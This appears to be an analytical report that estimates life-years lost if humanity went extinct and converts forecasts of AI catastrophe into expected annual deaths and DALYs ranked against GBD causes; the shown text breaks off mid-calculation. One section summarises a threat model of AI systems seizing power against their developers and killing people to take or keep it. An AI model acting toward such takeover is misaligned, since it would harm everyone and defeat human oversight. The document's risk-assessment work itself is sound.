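Lewis called the subtraction naive, and it gives too low an answer for three reasons. One reason is that its mean age of 38 is too high. United Nations population figures imply a mean of about 33 in 2018 and 34 now. The mean would be roughly 38 if births had been constant for a century and today's death rates had always applied, but births grew for most of that time, so the population is younger.

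Life expectancy is also higher than 70.5 years. The GBD's figures for 2023 were 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, according to KSL's *Global life expectancy back to pre-pandemic levels*. The UN's figure for both sexes together is about 73.5.

The third problem would remain even if both inputs were right. Life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, but someone aged 38 has already survived childhood.

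### Why subtracting the mean age gives too few years

Suppose one baby in ten dies at birth and everyone else lives to exactly 80. Life expectancy at birth is then 72. Subtracting a 38-year-old's age from 72 gives 34 remaining years, but that person will live another 42. The same calculation underestimates the remaining years of everyone alive by eight.

Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* against calculating remaining years by subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth, because this ignores that people have already survived to their current age. The error is most obvious for old people. For an 80-year-old, subtracting from 73.5 gives −6.5 years, although people of that age have eight or nine years left on average.

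A simple formula gives the size of the error in a stationary population, where annual births and death rates are constant. Let e be life expectancy at birth, and let c be the coefficient of variation of age at death (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

Take everyone alive at one moment. Long lives are over-represented among them, because a life of 80 years is in progress for four times as long as a life of 20. Weighting each life by its length gives an average full length of

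e × (1 + c²)

The chosen moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a life, so on average half of each life is over and half is still to come. The average age and the average number of years left are therefore the same:

average age = average years left = e × (1 + c²) / 2

Subtracting the average age from e gives e × (1 − c²) / 2, which falls short of the true average by

e × c²

In the example, the standard deviation of age at death is 24 years and the mean is 72, so c is one third and the shortfall is 72 × 1/9 = 8 years, as before. For the world, the standard deviation is about 20 years and the mean is 73.5, so the shortfall is about 5.4 years. The real population is not stationary, but calculating from its actual ages gives almost the same shortfall, 5.2 years.

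Correcting the mean age in Lewis's calculation to 34 raises the average loss from 32.5 years to about 36. Also correcting life expectancy to 73.5 raises it to 39, and accounting for people having already survived to their current ages raises it to 44.5.

### The sum by age band

The safest method is to skip averages and multiply the number of people in each age band by the years that people of that age have left. The populations below are round figures close to the UN's 2024 projections for the start of 2027. The last three columns use different life tables:

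| Age | People (billions) | Years left, world period table | Years left, GBD table | Years left, WHO table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1.32 | 71 | 84 | 87 |
| 10–19 | 1.37 | 62 | 74 | 77 |
| 20–29 | 1.23 | 52 | 64 | 67 |
| 30–39 | 1.19 | 43 | 54 | 57 |
| 40–49 | 1.05 | 34 | 44 | 47 |
| 50–59 | 0.90 | 25 | 35 | 37 |
| 60–69 | 0.66 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| 70–79 | 0.41 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| 80 and over | 0.17 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
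| Average years lost | | 44.5 | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| Total life-years (billions) | 8.30 | 370 | 459 | 482 |

The period table is the best of the three for estimating how much life people would lose. Its figures are too low in that it assumes death rates will never change, when they will probably keep falling. But it also gives every child the world's average life expectancy, which makes its figures too high because a large share of children live in countries where life expectancy is below average.

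The GBD column uses the reference life table from the study's 2019 round. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, reprints some of its values, such as 74.07 remaining years at age 15 and 25.68 at 65. The table combines the lowest death rates observed at each age, so it gives people up to late middle age about ten more years than the period table.

For its 2000-2015 estimates, the WHO used a still higher figure of 92 years at birth, the highest life expectancy projected for 2050. It chose a projection because some of the experts it consulted objected to using any country's current death rates, since even the lowest include preventable deaths (Mathers 2017, *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2015*).

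Which life table to use depends on the question. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses the Netherlands' own life table to estimate what Dutch health policy could gain, but recommends a reference table for comparing countries. The same reasoning applies to extinction. The figure for how much life people would lose is 44.5 years. A comparison with malaria in the GBD needs 55.3 years instead, because the GBD counts malaria deaths with its own table, which assumes longer lives. Using 44.5 years for extinction alongside the GBD's published figure for malaria would understate extinction's relative burden by about a fifth.

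People under 20 are a third of the population but would account for 46% of the life-years lost on the GBD's table, while people over 60 are 15% of the population and would account for 6%. On the GBD's 2010 table, the average loss per death would be 52.7 years in an extinction, compared with about 42 in the pandemics simulated by Madhav and colleagues, because extinction would not kill older people at a higher rate than the young.

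Wide age bands can cause a large error in this calculation. To compare countries' losses from COVID-19, Madden divided each country's years of life lost by its "potential" years of life lost, which is the loss if everyone in the country died. He calculated this potential loss by multiplying the number of people in each age band by the GBD's remaining years for their age. But his data had only five age bands, and he used the remaining years at the upper end of each, so each person aged 15 to 64 counted as losing only 25.68 years. For a standard European population, his values give an average of 31 years per person, compared with about 48 using the middle of each band.

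Madden deliberately used the upper end of each age band to get a lower bound on life-years lost. This was reasonable for a disease whose victims aged 15 to 64 were mostly near the top of that range, but extinction would kill everyone in it.

### Discounting and age weights

Before its 2010 round, the GBD counted some years of life more than others. It discounted future years at 3% a year, so a year that someone would have lived 23 years after their death counted half as much as one they would have lived immediately after it. It also weighted years by the age at which people would have lived them. The weight was zero at birth, rose to about 1.5 at age 25, and fell to about 0.5 by age 80.

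With a constant discount rate r, the value of L lost years is

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. At 3%, this can never exceed 33.3 years, however long the person would have lived. The 84 years that a five-year-old loses shrink to 31, and the 17 years that a 75-year-old loses shrink to 13. For the whole population, the average loss falls from 55.3 years to 25.6.

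Adding the age weights barely changes the average, which becomes 26.6 years. Children and young adults count for more, because they lose their heavily weighted twenties and thirties, and older people count for less. With both rules applied, Mathers values a death at 33 DALYs in infancy and about 36 between the ages of 5 and 20.

These rules applied to every cause, so their effect on a ranking depends on who dies of what. Extinction can be compared with a disease that kills people at 75:

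| Convention | Average extinction death | Death at 75 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBD table, all years equal | 55.3 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 3% discounting | 25.6 | 13.3 | 1.9 |
| 3% discounting and age weights | 26.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

Discounting alone would greatly narrow the gap between extinction and diseases of old age. Adding the age weights would make extinction look slightly worse relative to those diseases than it does today, even though its total would have halved.

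The GBD and the WHO have since dropped both rules from their estimates of disease burden. But Turner and colleagues point out that economic studies often discount the DALYs that a treatment prevents, in line with national guidelines. An undiscounted figure for extinction is therefore comparable with the GBD's totals but not with those studies' results.

### A reference lifespan of 100

The 2016 blog post *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* proposed a change in the other direction, with the GBD measuring deaths against what is biologically possible. It suggested a lifespan of 100, so anyone who died younger would lose the difference between 100 and their age at death.

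He estimated the effect on ordinary deaths in two ways. For the quick estimate, he added 14 years to every death in 2013, because the GBD's life expectancy at birth is 86, 14 years short of 100. This gave 764 million extra YLL a year. It is the same mistake as subtracting a mean age from life expectancy at birth, but here it makes the answer too high. On the GBD's table, someone who dies at 80 would otherwise have reached 91, so a lifespan of 100 adds only nine years. In his second estimate, he allowed for this and got 527 million, or 552 million including his pandemic estimate.

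Assuming a lifespan of 100 years, extinction would take an average of 100 − 34 = 66 years from each person, or 546 billion life-years in total. This is 25% more than the total from the 2010 table used in the post. But the same assumption would also have raised the world's DALYs from existing causes in 2013 by about 22%, so extinction's rank among causes would hardly change.

Measuring years lost against a fixed lifespan of 100 gives zero for a death at 100 and minus five for a death at 105. The GBD's table avoids this because its remaining life expectancy is above zero at every age.

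The next table lists the results, along with the expected loss per year at Lewis's annual probability of 0.01%. All rows except Lewis's use a population of 8.3 billion.

| Method | Average years lost | Total life-years (billions) | Expected life-years lost per year at 0.01% (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's estimate | 32.5 | 247 | 25 |
| World period table | 44.5 | 370 | 37 |
| GBD 2010 table | 52.7 | 438 | 44 |
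| GBD 2019 table | 55.3 | 459 | 46 |
| WHO table | 58.0 | 482 | 48 |
| Lifespan of 100 | 65.8 | 546 | 55 |
| GBD 2019 table, 3% discounting | 25.6 | 212 | 21 |
| The same with age weights | 26.6 | 221 | 22 |

The choice among undiscounted life tables changes the life-years lost per person by at most 30%, from 44.5 to 58. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* gives the GBD total for 2023 as 2.80 billion DALYs from all causes, so 46 million DALYs would be about 1.6% of that total.

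The GBD's figure for extinction would have risen by 5% between the 2010 and 2019 life tables, even with no change in the risk or in how long anyone could expect to live. Each round of the study recalculates all earlier years with its latest methods, and its results replace the previous ones. An extinction figure based on an old table therefore needs to be recalculated with the latest one before it is compared with these results.

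### Years in poor health and very long lives

All these totals count each lost year as a year of full health, although people would have spent some of those years ill. Lewis thought correcting for this would lower his figure, but not dramatically. The figure would halve only if people's average disability weight over those years were 0.5, which he compared to major depression or blindness.

The GBD makes no such correction, because its YLL depend only on age at death. An extinction figure meant for comparison with the GBD should therefore also omit it. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are more common in rich countries' health economics. QALY calculations usually include the correction, because they compare people with the average health of others their age.

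Lewis also raised the possibility that some people alive today might live extremely long lives if humanity survives, which could make the loss far larger. For example, a 10% chance that medicine will let everyone now alive reach 1,000 would add about 90 years to the average expected loss, more than doubling the GBD figure. The 10% is only an illustration, and no life table based on observed death rates or ordinary projections can include this possibility. But for anyone who takes it seriously, it matters more than the choice between the GBD's table and the WHO's.

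### Who counts if extinction comes later

So far, the population base has been everyone alive at the start of 2027. For an extinction in that year, there is little else it could be. For a later one, there are three options:

- **Everyone alive now, at their present ages.** This is the shortcut of multiplying today's population by today's average years left, whatever the date.
- **Everyone alive then.** This includes people who are not yet born.
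- **Today's people who are still alive then.** This leaves out everyone born after the start of 2027.

The table applies the GBD's 2019 life table to each of them. The later populations are again round figures close to UN projections, in which the world population grows from 8.3 billion to about 9.7 billion in 2050 and 10.2 billion in 2100.

| Year of extinction | Everyone alive now | Everyone alive then | Today's people still alive then |
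|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: deaths | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 2027: life-years lost | 459 billion | 459 billion | 459 billion |
| 2050: deaths | 8.3 billion | 9.7 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 2050: life-years lost | 459 billion | 495 billion | 258 billion |
| 2100: deaths | 8.3 billion | 10.2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 2100: life-years lost | 459 billion | 481 billion | 18 billion |

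The shortcut is a good approximation for everyone alive then. By 2100 there would be 23% more people, but they would be older, with an average of 47 years left instead of 55, and the two changes nearly cancel. Population growth slightly outweighs ageing, so the total loss would be slightly larger, although Lewis expected ageing to make it somewhat smaller. Updating the life table to reflect rising life expectancy would also offset some of the effect of ageing.

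The shortcut badly overstates the life-years that people alive today would lose. If everyone died in 2050, they would lose 258 billion life-years, a little over half the shortcut's figure. By 2100 the youngest of them would be 73, and the loss would be only 4% of the shortcut's figure.

If GBD researchers recorded the deaths of 2100, they would count everyone alive then, including people born after 2027. This base also suits anyone who thinks a death matters equally whenever it happens, and it suits some person-affecting views. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a 1,000-year timer, which harms the people it kills even though none of them exist when someone plants it. On such a view, their deaths count, but the happy lives their descendants would have had do not.

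Counting only people alive today who would still be alive at the time of extinction fits a narrower person-affecting view, on which only people who exist now matter. This oddly implies that the bomb would harm nobody if its timer outlasted everyone alive today.

An intermediate view would count particular future people, but only those who will exist whatever anyone does. Very few people meet this condition, because which child a couple has depends on the exact moment of conception, and even small changes in people's lives soon alter who is born. This view therefore ends up close to counting only today's people. If what matters is how many people there will be, and not which ones, everyone alive at a future date can be counted.

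If the extinction is decades away, some people alive now will have died by then and the rest will have aged. Counting everyone alive now at their present ages is therefore only a convenient approximation, and no moral view calls for it. People who think that preventing future lives is itself a loss will find the figures in every column too small. Kent, for example, counts 10^17 unborn people.

Counting life-years also assumes that death is bad because of the life it takes away. Lewis noted that people with other accounts of why death is bad may value his total less. Someone might think, for instance, that an infant has little stake yet in the life it would lead at 60. Much as the GBD's old discount rate did, this view would shrink the loss most for the very young, who contribute most to the total.

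### Totals over a century

The difference between these bases matters most when adding up the loss over a century. A 1% risk spread evenly over 100 years seems to imply 83 million expected deaths (1% of 8.3 billion) and 4.6 billion expected life-years lost. One objection is that these totals overstate the loss to people alive today, because over the century they gradually die of other causes and new people replace them, while those who remain get older and have less life to lose.

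The reply is correct. A person's lifetime risk is roughly the annual probability multiplied by their remaining life expectancy, and on the period table today's people have about 370 billion years left between them:

370 billion × 0.01% = 37 million expected deaths

That is 45% of the 83 million. Life-years fall by more because people age. If we project today's population forward in ten-year steps and average over the century, extinction at a random date would mean a loss of about 140 billion life-years. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is 1.4 billion life-years, less than a third of the 4.6 billion.

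This doesn't affect the figure for a single year. Lewis limited his estimate to one year for this reason, and noted that the same reduction in risk ten years later would be worth less to someone who counts only people alive now.

For longer periods, how much the shortcut overstates the loss depends on when the risk occurs. If the whole 1% risk were spread evenly over the next ten years, people alive today would lose about 90% as many expected life-years as the shortcut implies, because most of them would still be alive and not much older. If it were all in the last ten years of the century, they would lose almost none.

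## AI catastrophe: annual deaths and DALYs implied by current forecasts

If everyone died at the start of 2027, 8.3 billion people would lose an average of 55.3 years each, according to the GBD's reference life table. The only other number needed to calculate AI's expected annual deaths and DALYs is the probability that it causes extinction in a given year, which forecasters rarely give. They give probabilities by 2100, within a decade, or with no deadline, and often for events broader than extinction.

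### From a forecast to a yearly figure

Under a constant hazard, a 10% chance of extinction per century is an annual probability of 0.1053%. This gives

0.1053% × 8.3 billion = 8.74 million expected deaths per year

8.74 million × 55.3 = 483 million expected DALYs per year

The table applies the same steps to other probabilities. The 1% and 10% per century rows are round numbers for scale, and the other rows are actual forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

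| Probability of extinction | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year | Expected DALYs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per century | 0.01005% | 834,000 | 46 million |
| 10% per century | 0.105% | 8.7 million | 483 million |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.0049% | 405,000 | 22 million |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 0.039% | 3.2 million | 179 million |
| Above 10% within a decade (Evan Hubinger, 2026) | Above 1.05% | Above 87 million | Above 4.8 billion |

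Hubinger leads alignment science, or research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

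A 10% probability gives ten times as many expected deaths per year over a decade as over a century. Hubinger said *more* than 10%, so 87 million deaths per year is a minimum for that forecast, whereas the 120 deaths for the particle collider were a maximum. The annual DALY figure is higher than the GBD's 2.80 billion for all causes in 2023.

The estimate of 87 million expected deaths a year assumes a constant hazard. If the danger comes only from AI systems that don't exist yet, and all of it falls in the second five years, expected deaths would be zero for the first five years and about 173 million a year for the next five.

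A small change in the forecast period can change the annual figure a lot. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the estimate as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". A 10% risk over the 4.3 years from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is 2.4% a year, or about 200 million expected deaths a year, more than double the figure from Hubinger's original estimate.

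Some well-known estimates have no stated period, so annualising them requires guessing one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. The lower figure implies 87 million expected deaths a year if Hinton meant the next ten years, 29 million if he meant thirty years, and 8.7 million if he meant a century.

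The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose pandemic forecasts Clancy used. The experts' median implies eight times as many deaths as the superforecasters'. The two groups had four months to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

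These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they depended on how soon people in 2022 expected AGI. A follow-up survey told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers. The higher figures are more appropriate for someone who is now nearly sure of AGI by 2070, and they imply about 1.1 million and 6.6 million expected deaths a year.

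### Annual risk before and after 2030

Tournament participants also forecast the risk by 2030 and by 2050, which allows a separate annual probability for each period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These imply about 1,000 expected deaths a year up to 2030, 124,000 a year from 2031 to 2050, and 582,000 a year after that. The table's 405,000 is therefore about 390 times the figure that the superforecasters' medians imply for 2026. The experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, which imply 208,000, 4.5 million and 3.2 million expected deaths a year over the same periods.

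A newer survey allows the same calculation. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, asked a panel of AI experts about a global catastrophe caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The medians are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

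| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

To find the annual probability from 2031 to 2050 under rapid progress, start with the chance of getting through each period. There is a 99% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 95% chance of none by the end of 2050. So the chance of getting through those twenty years, for a world that has reached 2031 safely, is 0.95 ÷ 0.99:

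(1 − h)^20 = 0.9596, so h = 0.206%

The first period is only about four and a half years long, because the survey took place in the middle of 2026.

| Period | Annual probability, rapid progress | Annual probability, slow progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.22% | 0.018% | 12.5 |
| 2031–2050 | 0.21% | 0.046% | 4.5 |
| 2051–2100 | 0.11% | 0.020% | 5.3 |
| Constant hazard to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.027% | 5.2 |

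The hazard changes over time in both scenarios. Under rapid progress, the annual probability stays about the same until 2050 and then halves. Under slow progress, it more than doubles after 2030 before falling again. Spreading the risk evenly to 2100 would understate the current annual risk by more than a third in the rapid scenario and overstate it by half in the slow one.

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 12.5. The 2030 ratio is the relevant one for a comparison with this year's deaths from other causes.

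The drop after 2050 could come from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, even if the experts don't expect AI to become safer, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence of a lower risk. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the risk is zero, and a 15% chance that it is constant and high enough to give a two-thirds chance of catastrophe by 2100. The probability of catastrophe is then 1.0% by 2030, 4.5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which almost exactly matches the experts' forecasts for rapid progress.

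That explanation can't account for the slow scenario. Uncertainty about a constant risk can make the annual probability fall, but never rise. If the medians reflect a typical expert's view, that expert must think AI will become more dangerous after 2030. (They may not reflect any one person's view, since the median answers for different dates can come from different people.)

When it is uncertain which scenario will happen, the overall annual probability is the average of the two scenarios' probabilities, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If the two are equally likely and anything in between is ignored, the average is 0.12% a year until 2030. The slow scenario may be less likely than that, however. Axios reported in September 2026 that the most advanced AI had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, cyber capability and speeding up AI research.

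In 2022 the tournament's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the 2026 panel's median was higher only for 2030, though the two groups had different members.

### How many people the catastrophe kills

As with pandemics, a threshold of 10% of the world's population (830 million people today) leaves expected deaths uncertain by a factor of ten. For the rest of this decade under rapid progress, the range is

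0.223% × 830 million = 1.9 million expected deaths per year

up to

0.223% × 8.3 billion = 18.5 million expected deaths per year

The tournament can narrow this because its experts forecast extinction as well as catastrophe. Their medians imply that about one in 18 AI catastrophes before 2031 would kill everyone, rising to about one in four between 2051 and 2100. Drawing a curve between the two thresholds, as for pandemics, gives an average share of people killed in an AI catastrophe of 28% before 2031, 46% from 2031 to 2050, and 50% after that.

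The table applies these shares to the 2026 survey. It uses today's population and ages throughout and assumes the victims of a partial catastrophe are of average age.

| Scenario and period | Deaths per year if 10% die | Deaths per year, estimated share | Deaths per year if everyone dies | DALYs per year, estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, mid-2026 to 2030 | 1.9 million | 5.1 million | 18.5 million | 280 million |
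| Rapid, 2031–2050 | 1.7 million | 7.9 million | 17.1 million | 440 million |
| Rapid, 2051–2100 | 900,000 | 4.4 million | 9.0 million | 250 million |
| Slow, mid-2026 to 2030 | 150,000 | 410,000 | 1.5 million | 23 million |
| Slow, 2031–2050 | 380,000 | 1.8 million | 3.8 million | 98 million |
| Slow, 2051–2100 | 170,000 | 830,000 | 1.7 million | 46 million |

Under rapid progress, expected deaths based on the estimated shares are highest between 2031 and 2050. The annual probability of a catastrophe is slightly lower in that period than before 2031, but the catastrophes are deadlier on average.

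A smooth curve may suit AI less well than pandemics. An AI that could kill half of humanity might well be able to kill everyone, in which case most catastrophes would lie near one end of the range. If a quarter of catastrophes killed everyone and the rest barely reached the threshold, the average share would be

25% × 100% + 75% × 10% = 32.5%

At the other extreme, if the rest killed nearly everyone, it would be close to 100%. The estimated shares also combine one group's 2022 extinction forecasts with another group's 2026 catastrophe forecasts. These shares are better than assuming that every catastrophe kills 10% or 100%, but the DALY figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

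### Why the median forecast gives too few deaths

All the group forecasts so far are medians. But expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, so they require an average probability too.

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction this century at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 40%, and that we have no reason to trust one more than another. The median is 1%, which gives 83 million expected deaths over the century. But if each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction is the mean of the five:

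(0.1 + 0.4 + 1 + 5 + 40) ÷ 5 = 9.3%

That gives 772 million expected deaths.

In forecasts of rare disasters, the mean is usually above the median because most answers lie close to zero and can't go below it, while a few are very high. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, a forum post, cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If the question covered a century and every such outcome killed everyone, the median would imply an average of 4.2 million expected deaths a year and the mean 13.4 million.

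The gap was wider still in the 2022 tournament. Converting each participant's forecast of AI extinction by 2100 to an annual probability, and leaving out the handful who answered exactly zero, gives these results for experts and superforecasters together:

| Way of combining the forecasts | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log odds | 0.0055% | 455,000 |
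| Median | 0.0129% | 1.1 million |
| Mean | 0.120% | 10 million |

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives very low answers a lot of influence. At least one forecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 100 billion. In an ordinary mean, that answer has almost the same effect as 1 in 10,000, since both are close to zero, but it lowers an average of log odds much more.

The mean, by contrast, is sensitive to extreme answers. The most pessimistic participant gave a probability equivalent to 3.2% a year, and this one answer out of about 160 accounts for about a sixth of the mean. An extreme answer would have a greater effect in a smaller group. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In a panel of 30 people, that answer alone would add 3.3 percentage points to the mean, which is more than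 the 3% median of the tournament's AI experts.

The mean is the right average for expected deaths, but an unweighted mean is right only if every forecaster deserves equal trust. Anyone who thinks Yampolskiy is less likely to be right than the others should give that forecast less weight. Using the median is a poor substitute for this weighting because it does not reflect how high the high forecasts are, including those from forecasters who may deserve trust.

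The figures from the 2026 survey are therefore probably too low as expected values. If the ratio of its mean to its median were the same as in the survey of AI experts, the estimate for the rest of this decade under rapid progress would rise from 5.1 million to about 17 million expected deaths a year. The true ratio could be quite different because the surveys used different questions and experts.

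### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. Such a catastrophe need not kill anyone, so his estimate does not imply the 8.7 million expected deaths a year that the first table gives for a 10% probability.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from two other outcomes that such estimates often include. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses what it needs to rebuild a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still live long and prosperous lives, in which case the GBD would record no deaths or DALYs from disempowerment.

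In everyday conversation, people use "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, even more loosely. Some mean extinction, while others mean collapse or loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That figure can't be converted into expected deaths without knowing how many people he thinks would die in that case.

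Ryan Greenblatt tried to supply the missing step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by an AI safety organisation. Assuming that AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, Greenblatt guessed that there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that otherwise about 35% of people die on average. The expected share killed is then

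25% + 75% × 35% = 51%

The largest part of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, comes from AI systems expanding their industry until Earth is uninhabitable. The remaining 10 points or so come from AI systems killing people to take or keep power, or because they want people dead. Greenblatt thought extinction less likely than not because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. One commenter gave only a 10–15% chance that they would have any such preference, which would put the expected share of people killed much closer to 100%.

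On Greenblatt's figures, a 10% chance of AI takeover per century means about 4.4 million expected deaths a year instead of 8.7 million. Multiplying by 55.3 DALYs per death gives about 245 million DALYs, but this is too high for two reasons. Greenblatt counted extinction up to 300 years after a takeover, and decades after a takeover, people alive today would have fewer years left to lose or would already have died. Greenblatt also counted it as a death if someone's mind was changed so drastically, without their consent, that they became a very different person, which the GBD would not record as a death.

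Treating existential catastrophe as extinction can also underestimate deaths, because a disaster that killed 60% of humanity would not count as existential if the survivors could recover. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Their median forecasts were higher, at 32% and 1%, for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. These imply expected deaths of at least 19% and 0.6% of humanity. Treating every existential catastrophe as extinction gives about the same figure for the concerned group, but only a fifth as much for the sceptics. Some of the deaths in the 60% forecasts may have causes other than AI.

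Other surveys define a catastrophe so broadly that their probabilities can hardly be converted into expected deaths. Experts in a University of Queensland study (2026) assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, assuming nobody acts to reduce them. They gave 18 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A 10% chance over five years would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year if every such outcome killed exactly a million people, but possibly none if the outcomes were all financial losses.

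The 2026 expert panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The panel's median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 62%, compared with 5% for a global catastrophe under rapid progress. If the event killed exactly 50 people, a 62% probability would imply 31 expected deaths in total, or slightly more than one a year.

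## Where AI risk would rank among the leading causes of disease burden

Forecasts of AI catastrophe imply from about 1,000 to more than 87 million expected deaths a year, depending on the forecaster and the period. Heart disease killed 8.9 million people in 2023, so AI could rank far above or below it. AI's rank also depends on whether causes are ranked by deaths or DALYs.

### The leading causes in 2023

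In 2023, by the GBD's estimates, 60.0 million people died, and the total burden was 2.80 billion DALYs, made up of 1.81 billion YLL and 990 million YLD. These are the ten leading Level 3 causes on each measure, with deaths from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* and DALYs from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*:

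| Rank | By deaths (millions) | By DALYs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ischaemic heart disease, 8.91 | Ischaemic heart disease, 193 |
| 2 | Stroke, 6.79 | Neonatal disorders, 170 |
| 3 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), 3.43 | Stroke, 157 |
| 4 | Lower respiratory infections, 2.50 | Lower respiratory infections, 98.7 |
| 5 | Alzheimer's and other dementias, 2.21 | Diabetes, 90.2 |
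| 6 | Lung cancer, 2.04 | Road injuries, 75.3 |
| 7 | Diabetes, 2.00 | COPD, 74.9 |
| 8 | Neonatal disorders, 1.63 | Falls, 74.3 |
| 9 | Chronic kidney disease, 1.52 | Low back pain, 70.4 |
| 10 | Hypertensive heart disease, 1.49 | Diarrhoeal diseases, 56.5 |

Neonatal disorders, such as complications of premature birth, rise from eighth place by deaths to second by DALYs because newborns who die lose more years of life than anyone else. Low back pain causes no deaths, but it disables so many people that it ranks ninth by DALYs. Depression, anxiety and hearing loss are also in the top 15 by DALYs.

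Several infectious diseases come just below the top ten. Diarrhoeal diseases killed 1.11 million people, tuberculosis 1.01 million, HIV/AIDS 833,000 and malaria 670,000. By DALYs, malaria ranks 15th (51.6 million), HIV/AIDS 20th (45.1 million) and tuberculosis 21st (43.6 million).

### AI forecasts on both lists

The next table treats AI as one more Level 3 cause. The two rows for the 2026 expert panel use the estimated share of people killed in a catastrophe, and the other rows are for extinction.

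| Forecast | Expected deaths per year | Rank by deaths | Expected DALYs per year | Rank by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 405,000 | Outside top 25 | 22 million | Outside top 25 |
| 2026 panel, slow progress, to 2030 | 410,000 | Outside top 25 | 23 million | Outside top 25 |
| 1% per century | 834,000 | 18th | 46 million | 18th |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 3.2 million | 4th | 179 million | 2nd |
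| 2026 panel, rapid progress, to 2030 | 5.1 million | 3rd | 280 million | 1st |
| 10% per century | 8.7 million | 2nd | 483 million | 1st |
| Above 10% within a decade (Hubinger, 2026) | Above 87 million | Above all causes combined | Above 4.8 billion | Above all causes combined |

At an extinction risk of 10% per century, AI would rank just behind heart disease in expected annual deaths but would account for two and a half times as many expected DALYs. At 1% per century, it would be about level with HIV/AIDS on both measures.

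The panel's ranks for AI under rapid progress depend on what share of humanity a catastrophe kills. AI would rank eighth by deaths and fourth by DALYs if each catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people, and first by both measures if each killed everyone.

### The probability that matches each cause

One can also reverse the calculation to find the probability of extinction that would cause the same expected burden as a given disease. This needs no forecast, so readers can compare the result with their own estimate of the probability.

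If everyone died, the loss would be 459 billion DALYs. For heart disease, the matching annual probability is therefore

193 million ÷ 459 billion = 0.042%

and, under a constant hazard, the probability per century is

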